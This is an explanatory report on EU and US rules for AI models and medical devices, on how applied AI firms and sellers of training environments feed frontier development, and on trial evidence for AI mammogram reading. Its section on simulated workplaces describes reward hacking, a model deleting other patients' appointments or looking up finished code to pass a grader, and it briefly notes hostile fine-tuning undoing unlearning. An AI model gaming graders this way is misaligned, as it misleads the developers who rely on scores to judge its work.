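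If the hospital doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of 10²³ FLOP instead. The hospital's compute is still less than 1/200 of that. Keeping the model in-house would not have exempted the hospital, because the Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to a service for other people or affects their rights.

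The result is much the same for a bigger model. With 400 billion parameters and the same 15 trillion tokens, the original training takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. Fine-tuning on the letters now takes 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the limit rises in proportion. The Commission made the limit relative so that the same change to a small model and to a large one gets the same treatment. The original developer keeps its duties for systemic risk, and the hospital acquires none. If the hospital had used more than a third of the original training compute, it would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model and had to notify the Commission. The Commission admits that few modifications meet this test today and calls it mainly forward-looking.

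### Medical devices and intended use

Both the US and the EU regulate medical software by its intended use, which depends largely on what the manufacturer says the product is for. The arithmetic above therefore doesn't determine whether the hospital may use the model on patients.

In the US, a product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that the new product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. A device can be cleared on this comparison without a trial of whether patients do better. If there is no suitable older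 product, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can ask the FDA to create a new category. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

The mammogram reader is a device under these rules, but the clinic's scheduling product is not, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative tasks such as managing appointments. Both classifications hold even if the scheduling product uses a model that OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity and the mammogram reader was trained with less compute than a typical chatbot.

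European device law works similarly. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that, under the AI Act, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is automatically "high-risk" if the device needs such an assessment. The great majority of AI medical devices do. Their makers will have to meet the Act's requirements on data quality, human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy as well as those in device law.

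The medical-device industry wanted these requirements handled through device law alone, and the European Parliament proposed a version of this. The final Omnibus did not adopt that proposal but gave manufacturers another year, until 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and that only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared.

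The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This could help the maker of a scanner that uses AI to arrange images on the screen, but not the maker of the mammogram reader, because the reader is itself the regulated product.

Outside medicine, the European Commission's *AI Act* also lists software that sorts job applicants' CVs and some credit-scoring systems as high-risk. Rules for stand-alone systems like these apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Even a tiny statistical model with no prospect of crossing a dangerous-capability threshold would be high-risk if it sorted CVs, because it could unfairly deny someone a job.

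Regulating by intended use suits narrow systems better than general models. The maker of a narrow system can name its task, and regulators can ask for its error rate on that task. A chatbot's developer can say the product is not for medical use, but people will still ask it about their symptoms.

### The dispute over training compute

The obvious objection to compute thresholds is that compute does not measure harm. A mammogram reader that misses tumours can injure many women, and a regulator cannot learn from its training compute how often it misses them. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argues more broadly that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Better training methods let developers get the same ability from less compute, and models can also do better after training by working longer on each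 question. The European Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

The Commission's method of counting compute adds to the problem. When a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, the compute used to train the large model need not count towards the smaller one's total. Compute used to generate private training data does count, even if the developer discards most of that data, but a distilled model can still be considerably more capable than you would expect from its official total.

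Defenders of compute thresholds reply that training compute is one of the few things a regulator can know early. A developer can estimate it before training, to within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) conclude in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is currently the best metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. They would use it only as an initial filter, not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

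This is a good defence of the 10²⁵ threshold, where the figure triggers an assessment and the developer can contest it. It is weaker for the one-third rule, because a few steps of hostile fine-tuning can undo unlearning, as Rathi and Radford noted, and those steps take far less than a third of a model's training compute.

The compute test separates narrow models from general ones better than its critics might expect, mainly because the Commission also looks at what a model produces and how many tasks it can do. The remaining gap is specialised models that are hazardous in their own field. For example, a DNA model sold as a research tool would normally be neither a general-purpose model under the EU test nor a medical device.

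These laws also don't measure how much a project helps the next frontier model. When counting a model's training compute, the European Commission lets developers leave out compute whose only benefit is what people learn from it, such as experiments that lead to more efficient training. That is sensible for estimating what one model can do, but those lessons can make later models cheaper to train.

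## How applied work can still feed frontier development

An applied project can improve frontier models, or speed up their development, without training a large model itself. It can pay a frontier developer, supply training material, attract investment, pass on skilled staff or publish a useful method. A project's capability spillover is whatever it contributes in these ways, intentionally or not. This spillover is tiny for most applications, but some companies that describe their work as automating office jobs exist mainly to produce it.

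### A customer that pays $1 million a year

Suppose the clinic-scheduling firm pays $1 million a year to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic filed detailed accounts in autumn 2026 because it plans to sell shares to the public, so outsiders can estimate how much of the fee ends up in frontier work:

contribution = payment × share left after serving the customer × share of the remainder spent on research and training

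The main cost of serving customers is the computers that run the model. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that this cost Anthropic $2.7 billion in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion, or 60 cents per dollar of revenue. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and that less than a third of it went on serving customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the same months. Serving customers therefore cost at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue in that period, down from 60 cents in 2025.

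Anthropic's operating costs for that half-year were about $17 billion. About $3 billion went to serving customers, and perhaps $6 billion of the remaining $14 billion was compute for research and training. That is 43% of the remainder, so half is a reasonable guess once research staff are included.

$1,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = $400,000

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. If about two-thirds still goes to research and training, that is roughly $26 billion a year. The scheduling firm's $400,000 is 0.0015% of that amount, enough to pay for about eight minutes of research and training.

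Using OpenAI's budget gives a similar result. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and in 2025 it divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. Changing the assumptions about Anthropic makes little difference. With the 2025 cost figures, the contribution falls to about $235,000, or five minutes. If Anthropic spent everything left after serving costs on research, the contribution would be $820,000, or 17 minutes.

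Even eight minutes is probably an overestimate, because Anthropic isn't short of money. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses the company as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. If chips and data centres are scarcer than cash, another $400,000 may go unspent. Anthropic could probably also sell another customer the computing capacity that the scheduling firm uses.

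One reason to adjust the estimate upwards is that revenue helps attract investment. Suppose, very generously, that every dollar of fees brought in ten dollars of investment and Anthropic spent all of it on research. The scheduling firm would then be responsible for $10 million, or about three and a half hours.

But the effect is small mainly because the firm is small. By the central estimate, 40 cents of every dollar it pays in fees goes into frontier research, and a customer a hundred times larger would fund that research at the same rate. A founder who thinks frontier research is very harmful should compare the harm from those 40 cents with the good the product does per dollar of fees, rather than be reassured by the eight-minute figure.

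### The application market as a whole

The scheduling firm would be one of more than 1,900 Anthropic customers that pay over $1 million a year. The investment research site Sacra reports that the roughly 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 contributed $26.1 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers contributed the rest. Many of the large customers buy Claude for their own staff and don't build products on it, so the application market accounts for only part of the $26.1 billion, though it is still a large part of the funding for the next model.

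Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and argues that such growth, with the funding it attracts, lets Anthropic and OpenAI buy compute faster than the rest of the industry. By late May, Anthropic had agreed to rent an entire data centre and part of a second from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Rijo reports that Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, had reached $895 billion by November. Anthropic could make commitments this large only because it expected a great many customers.

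Frontier development would not noticeably slow down if the scheduling firm closed, but it probably would if every application company stopped buying from frontier developers, because investors would have much less reason to fund those developers. People who argue about whether applications "feed the frontier" are often talking about different cases, some about a single firm and others about the whole market.

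### How a simulated workplace trains a model

Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task in a simulated workplace called a training environment, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

The scheduling firm could build a training environment by copying its own calendar software, filling the copy with invented patients, and writing tasks such as moving one patient's appointment to the first free slot after Tuesday. A grader would compare the final calendar with the correct one. If a model tried the task 64 times and succeeded twice, training could reinforce what it did in those two attempts. If it always failed or always succeeded, training would have no difference between attempts to learn from.

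The grader also has to be hard to cheat. If it checked only that patient's appointment, the model might learn to delete other people's appointments to make room. This is called reward hacking. In programming tasks, a model may look up a later version of the code that already contains the solution. Barber and Denain studied the environment market for Epoch AI's newsletter, collecting answers from 18 people at environment start-ups, frontier developers and smaller AI laboratories. Reward hacking was the quality problem that interviewees raised most consistently.

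Their interviewees mostly quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other laboratories.

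Mathematics and programming came first because computers can check the answers easily. Barber and Denain found that office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets, has since become a major area of growth. One founder expected it to "explode", because laboratories favour work that is both valuable and easy to measure, as routine office work often is.

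In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That would be about 4% of the $26 billion estimated above. Environments matter more than this share suggests, because a developer without good tasks wastes much of the compute it spends on reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain call the supply of tasks and environments a key bottleneck. Many of their interviewees sell environments and so have an interest in saying this, but the size of the contracts suggests that the buyers agree.

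The payment estimate gets the direction of the effect wrong for a seller of environments. The frontier developer pays the seller, so counting fees alone would suggest that the seller takes money away from frontier research. But the developer pays because it expects the improvement to its model to be worth more than the tasks cost.

### Mechanize and its competitors

Three former Epoch AI employees founded Mechanize in 2025. It describes itself as a software company that builds training environments and sells them to the leading AI laboratories. The environments simulate tasks such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug. Mechanize is concentrating on software engineering for now, but ultimately wants to make it possible to automate every kind of economically valuable work. It trains no models directly and has no plans for a consumer product.

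Mechanize does not clearly fit the distinction between capabilities companies and product companies, because it neither trains a frontier model nor sells an application built on one. The definition of frontier capability work still covers it, because its product is meant to make the most capable general models more capable. That would remain true if it moved from debugging to a routine task such as processing invoices.

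Two firms could both truthfully tell investors that they automate routine work, such as processing invoices, even if only one of them contributes to frontier development. The first trains a narrow system to read the supplier, date and amount from a scanned page, and sells it to accounts departments. That system only reads invoices. The second builds a simulated accounts department and sells it to Anthropic and OpenAI, where it helps train a general model. That model may also get better at following long procedures or recovering from its own mistakes.

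It is unclear how much of that skill carries over to other work. One researcher told Barber and Denain that good tasks should draw on common skills, and a founder said that training on mathematics transfers relatively poorly. But even without transfer, learning accounting makes a frontier model more capable.

Mechanize's founders believe that automating most work would bring very fast growth and much higher living standards, and they are less worried than many in the field about AI escaping human control. If they are right, the spillover is a benefit. Their critics replied that a company cannot automate the whole economy without also speeding up the development of superhuman AI researchers. Both sides largely agree that Mechanize contributes to faster AI progress, but they disagree about whether that is good.

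Other companies sell simulated versions of more ordinary jobs. In March 2026, Deeptune raised $43 million to simulate the work of accountants, customer support staff and others. The company says it has built hundreds of environments for leading laboratories, and that these have already helped models get better at operating ordinary software (Lazarus, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A to build ‘training gyms’*). This is the seller's own account, but it is specific and fits with what the laboratories are buying. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with human-labelled data, bought Deeptune in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

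The investors are often people from the companies that buy the product. An OpenAI researcher put money into Deeptune. Insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped Bespoke Labs, another environment company, raise $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In October, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft joined a $16 million investment in Plato, which builds simulated jobs for AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Suleyman had also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which opposes a race to replace people. The two are not strictly contradictory, but they show that a preference for "tools" gives little guidance on which companies to support.

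Ordinary software firms can become suppliers too. Barber and Denain point to partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and between OpenAI and the online-shopping companies Shopify and Stripe. They don't know the terms, but they think the software firms probably often help create tasks or environments, because a product's maker knows its unusual cases best. Other firms resist, such as Amazon, which has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a tool that shops for users.

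User activity is another source of training material. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn what its users do into training tasks for its own models. An application that runs on another developer's model may pass similar records to that developer, depending on the contract. For anyone who wants to limit how much their application contributes to frontier development, the contract's data clause probably matters more than the price.

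### Investment, people and published methods

ChatGPT is the clearest case of an application that attracted investment to the whole field. It was a chat window around a model that OpenAI already had. After its launch in late 2022, frontier language models gained hundreds of millions of users, and sales of AI chips by Nvidia, the leading maker, more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis of frontier compute. Some of the chips bought in this boom were later used to train stronger models. ChatGPT shows that an application can affect the frontier by changing what investors believe, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a clinic's scheduling tool, because it was extraordinarily popular and belonged to a frontier developer.

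Applied work also competes with frontier developers for hardware. The same analysis found that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller language models, biology models and other systems. When chips are scarce, a company that rents them to train a robot leaves slightly fewer for everyone else. The rental price of chip time had risen by about 30% in 2026 when the analysis appeared. Over several years, this demand also encourages manufacturers to build more chips. Narrow systems might therefore slow frontier development a little at first and speed it up later, and the net effect is uncertain.

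There is much less evidence about how people move between firms. Deeptune's team of about 20 included engineers and operators from Anthropic and from Scale AI, a data supplier. Its chief executive advertised it as one of the few places in New York to "work on frontier AI or AGI". So people move between frontier developers and their suppliers. An engineer who learns to build agents at an office-software firm could take that skill to OpenAI, but the firm may equally keep the engineer on harmless work for ten years. Nobody seems to have good figures for how often each happens.

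Published methods could help frontier developers more than fees do, because these developers spend most of their research compute on finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The shares were 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Much of the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

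A paper that spared Anthropic 1% of its research compute would save about $260 million a year, 650 times the scheduling firm's contribution. Few applied papers could save anything close to that. A cheaper way to train any large neural network might be useful for language models, but a better way to align mammograms taken from different angles would not be. Ideas have mostly moved from frontier research to applied work. For example, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, has since improved models in biology and robotics.

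Denain and Wu list other ways for knowledge to spread, including rumours, training on a competitor's outputs, and learning that something is possible. But they are explaining how weaker developers catch up with the frontier, and they call their evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies. It is weak support for the idea that hospital AI teams are teaching OpenAI much.

### Should people who worry about AI found product companies?

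The 2023 LessWrong post *AI capabilities vs AI products* distinguished companies that advance AI from companies that use it, and set out the main arguments about founding a product company. One is that the fees product companies pay to AI developers fund research. Company accounts now provide good evidence for this, but they also show that one small firm's fees make almost no difference.

The post replied that language models might become a commodity, with so many sellers that none would make much profit, leaving developers little to spend on research. This has partly come true. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, describes a price war in which Meta sells its Muse Spark model near or below cost to undercut competitors that need the income. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue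 by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. But its revenue still grew by 47% in those three months, and most of it was left after the cost of serving the models, so the most capable models are not yet a commodity.

A founder can still use the cheaper options on the market. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers pays the developer nothing. If a firm buys access to a model below cost, the developer loses a little money on each request, though it presumably expects to gain in some other way.

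If the scheduling firm adopts a stronger model, its competitors may have to do the same, which rewards developers for building even stronger models. The post replied that a monopolist might invest just as heavily, citing Bell Labs, the research arm of the old American telephone monopoly. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is supported by measurements.

The argument about displacement has even less support. Someone who builds a calorie counter may push the person who would have built it into fitness coaching, who pushes someone else into management software, and so on until somebody takes a senior job at OpenAI. The post includes the objection that such chains take years and that the displaced person may return to ordinary programming, and the reply that displaced people are more likely to end up in capability work than in safety work, partly because it pays better. It gives no data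 for any of these steps. Displacement can also count in the founder's favour, because if someone else would have built the same calorie counter and paid the same fees, founding the company adds nothing to frontier development.

Supporters of product companies also argue that a founder could get rich and fund safety research. At the central estimate, a firm that pays $1 million in fees would have to give $400,000 to match its contribution to frontier research dollar for dollar. Safety research has much less money, so a smaller gift might be enough. But most start-ups never make their founders rich, and the post added that those who succeed might do so too late. The best-documented sum comes from a frontier developer, Anthropic, which recorded a $2 billion charge in the third quarter for a programme that matches employees' donations, not all of which need go to AI safety. The charge shows that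 AI wealth can reach charities, but it offers little support for starting a product company.

Small firms seem the least likely to influence AI developers. The post suggested that people who care about safety might be useful as important customers of the developers. But about 250 companies pay Anthropic more than $10 million a year, so a company that pays $1 million has little leverage. Founding a developer gives more influence but is itself frontier work, and the post pointed out that people who cared deeply about safety had founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

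The launch of Mechanize reopened the debate in 2025. In a reply to *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, a discussion on the same forum, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he thought almost all start-ups were good for the world. He thought the harmful ones were a small set that bet on very powerful AGI or sped up AI-driven research. He worried that people who expect such technology are unusually likely to start those companies, because that is where their beliefs give them an advantage over other investors. He counted Midjourney and Suno, which generate images and music, among the companies that do good, but allowed that they might draw investment into AI.

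Another participant first claimed that every for-profit company founded by safety-conscious people had done net harm, then limited the claim to general-purpose frontier companies. This person thought narrow companies with useful products and almost no chance of accelerating AGI were probably good. Much of the apparent disagreement disappeared once people specified which companies they meant.

A company can also change after people have judged it. One list in the discussion put Cursor among the neutral or debatable companies because it applied AI to a specific problem. Barber and Denain later described it as one of the new laboratories that make training tasks from user data. A founder who intends to stay narrow may find it hard to do so when investors want growth and the company has valuable data. One reader proposed selling someone else an option to buy the company for $1 billion, so that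 the founders would gain nothing by making it worth more than that. Nobody in the discussion named a company that had tried this.

### Five projects compared

The table runs from the least spillover to the most, for projects of roughly similar size.

| Project | What reaches frontier developers | Likely spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital trains its own imaging model | Almost nothing, unless the team publishes a general method | Negligible |
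| Firm fine-tunes an open model and runs it itself | No fees, perhaps some reputation for the model's developer | Very small |
| Application on a commercial model | Fees, and possibly user data | Small, about 40 cents per dollar of fees |
| Coding agent on a commercial model | High fees, records of skilled work, and faster AI research | Moderate to large |
| Seller of training environments | Tasks designed to improve frontier models | Large |

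The imaging model costs very little to train. RETFound, the retinal model, took eight chips two weeks to train, or about 2,700 chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for a newer chip, that comes to $4,000 to $8,000, paid to whoever owns the chips. The firm with the open model also pays mainly for computing. If the model's developer is trying to reach the frontier, having many users could help it raise money, but one more user makes little difference.

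The coding agent contributes far more to frontier development than the scheduling product, even if the two firms buy from the same developer. Programming and other agent work drove much of the growth in demand for frontier models in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's May analysis. AI researchers also write code, so a better coding agent can speed up the work of building its successor. Rijo reports that Anthropic, in its amended filing, warns investors it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A coding company deserves limited credit or blame for that progress if it only resells access to someone else's model, and more if it trains models on its users' work.

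A seller of training environments comes last because its customers pay it to help improve frontier models. The order holds only for companies of similar size, since a very large coding company could easily have a greater total effect than a small seller. A project can also move between rows. If the scheduling firm sold a frontier developer a working copy of its calendar with a few thousand graded tasks, it would move from the middle of the table to the bottom row, even though its service to patients would stay the same.

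## AI that reads medical images

A hospital that trains its own imaging model contributes almost nothing to frontier development, so the main question about such models is whether they help patients. Large randomised trials have partly answered this for breast screening and colonoscopy, the two uses with the strongest evidence of benefit according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Trials in diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis have been smaller, but some followed patients after the scan.

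### From a scan to a score

A digital mammogram is a grid of millions of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Many image models are convolutional neural networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position the network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. A filter with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right gives a large total where dark tissue lies to the left of bright tissue, so it picks out vertical edges. The next layer applies its own filters to those totals and can respond to combinations of edges. Later layers respond to larger patterns, such as a lump with a spiky outline. Training sets the weights, so nobody designs the filters by hand.

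The last layer combines everything into a single number, z, and usually converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If z is −3 the score is about 0.05, and if z is 2 it is about 0.88.

A screening examination normally has four images, two of each breast, so a system also has to combine several results. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe a product from the German company Vara that combines the scores for a woman's new images with those for any earlier ones. Vara trained its models on more than two million images, with labels from radiologists' reports and biopsies. Radiologists also outlined findings on more than 200,000 images.

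Screening programmes must decide how to use the score. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (double reading). A programme can use the score for triage, sending low-scoring scans to one radiologist instead of two. It can also let the AI replace the second reader, or have it mark suspicious areas for a radiologist to look at again. Each use needs a threshold, and raising it reduces false alarms but misses more cancers. Vara set one threshold so that about 60% of examinations would count as normal, and a much higher one so that about 1.5% would trigger a warning.

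### The MASAI trial

The largest completed randomised trial of AI in breast screening is MASAI, run at four sites in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with Transpara, a commercial AI system. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

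For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were supposed to read the scan first and then switch on the marks, so that the marks would not influence their first reading. They kept the final decision and often overruled the system. It classed 1.2% of examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled 39% of them.

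| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. It also cut the number of readings by 44%, both in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women and in the whole trial. The reduction in hours may be smaller, because the scans that still needed two readers presumably took longer than average to read.

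The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that the rate was 12% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

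MASAI was designed as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, in this case a large saving in scarce radiologists' time. The margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers, and AI passed narrowly because the worst plausible result was an 18% increase. A 20% increase would have meant about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Statistics can't determine whether the time saved would justify that increase.

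The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is easy to misread. The researchers could only count cancers that somebody eventually found, so

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The interval rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Sensitivity was therefore 80.5% with AI (338 of 420 cancers found at screening) and 73.8% without (262 of 355). If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so most of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers.

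Random assignment made the two groups nearly identical, so they should have contained about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of these would probably otherwise have been found after the two years ended, and finding them early could be very valuable. Others may never have caused harm. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity.

### Why nobody has measured deaths

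Breast screening is meant to prevent deaths, and MASAI was far too small and short to detect an effect on them. If a tenth of the roughly 400 women with cancer in each group died of it within ten years, that would be about 40 deaths per group. If AI prevented a tenth of the deaths in its group, the groups would differ by four deaths, too few to distinguish from chance. A trial large enough to detect the effect would need many more women and a decade or more of follow-up, and by then the software would be long out of date.

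Interval cancers are a reasonable substitute because they tend to be more aggressive than those found by screening. The details in MASAI are mildly encouraging. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the control group, and 38 larger than two centimetres, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, and the numbers are small.

AI may be weak at detecting invasive lobular cancer, which is often hard to see on a mammogram. Screening with AI found 31 of these cancers, compared with 40 without it, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial used only one make of scanner, one AI product and 16 radiologists, nearly all with more than five years' experience, in a country that already recalls few women.

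### PRAIM and the problem of choice

The German PRAIM study was larger and closer to ordinary practice, but it was not randomised. It covered about 463,000 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose whether to use Vara's software for each examination. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist dismissed a scan that the software had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" warning appeared and showed where to look again.

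Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. The unadjusted rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. They differ from the estimates because some radiologists used Vara's viewer for examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult cases. As a result, the AI group received too many easy scans with no cancer.

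To correct for this, the researchers calculated the probability that each examination would end up in the AI group, given which radiologists were reading and how the AI had tagged it. They gave the most weight overall to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. An examination with a 90% probability counted as 0.1 if it was in the AI group and 0.9 if it was not. The method is sound if nothing else influenced which group an examination ended up in, and several checks supported it, including a test with an imaginary treatment that correctly showed almost no effect. But more than half of the reported increase depends on the correction, the researchers had to change their analysis plan to make it, and the team included Vara staff. PRAIM is good evidence that the benefit extends beyond Sweden, but weaker evidence of how large it is.

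The evidence for the safety net is the most direct, because the radiologist had already called the scan clear when the warning appeared. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, reading work would have fallen by 57% and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. However, those 20 women would have been told their scans were clear, and a programme would have to decide whether it could defend that.

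### Cancers that might never have mattered

In PRAIM, over half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Their rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. Doctors can't reliably tell which in situ cancers will become invasive. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and a woman may lose a breast to treatment she didn't need.

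MASAI's results are more reassuring on this point. Only 23 of the 76 additional cancers were in situ, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to progress. Neither study can show how many women were overdiagnosed. If AI mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier, later screening rounds should find fewer advanced ones, but checking this will take several more years.

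### Replacing the second reader

MASAI reduced the number of readings, but at least one radiologist still read every scan, usually with the AI's assessment available. Replacing the second reader with AI is simpler to organise. One radiologist and the AI each read the scan, and colleagues discuss it if either flags it. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, this arrangement found 4% more cancers than double reading and recalled 4% fewer women, according to Eisemann and colleagues.

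Britain is now testing AI mammogram reading on a much larger scale. The EDITH trial is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

Other researchers use the score to decide who should have a better test. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI system picked out women whose mammograms were clear but whose risk looked high. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This strongly supports giving MRI to the women the AI selected, but it does not show whether the AI selects them better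 than, say, age and breast density would.

### What happens at a new hospital

A model that performs well on past examinations can still need adjustment at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system had a sensitivity of 54% on 115,973 past examinations from five British screening services, against 44% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower. (Both sensitivities are lower than MASAI's because the researchers counted cancers that appeared over 39 months.) When the researchers ran the system live at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, its scores had shifted and they had to reset the threshold.

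The share of scans a model flags can change even when the patients don't. If a new scanner produces images with slightly more contrast, every score may rise a little. The model may still rank the scans in nearly the right order, but a threshold that used to flag 8% of women might now flag 12%. A hospital can correct this fairly easily if it notices, which requires comparing the share of flagged scans with the expected share from the first day of use. It is more serious if the model gets worse at ranking scans, for example because the hospital sees a kind of patient who was rare in the training data. That problem also takes longer to discover, because the hospital has to wait for the cancers to appear.

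### Diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis

In countries without enough radiologists, a scan that AI doesn't read may not be read at all. A less accurate system could therefore do more good there than a more accurate one would in countries where an expert would otherwise read the scan, provided that patients who test positive get treatment.

High blood sugar can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. Lasers or injections can usually prevent severe loss of sight if doctors find the damage in time, but patients often notice nothing until late. A clinic assistant can photograph the retina, and a model can decide within minutes whether the patient needs a specialist. In 2018 Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published a trial of one such system, made by a company he founded, with 900 people at ten American primary-care sites. The system's sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 91%. US regulators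 allowed it to make the referral decision without a doctor reading the image.

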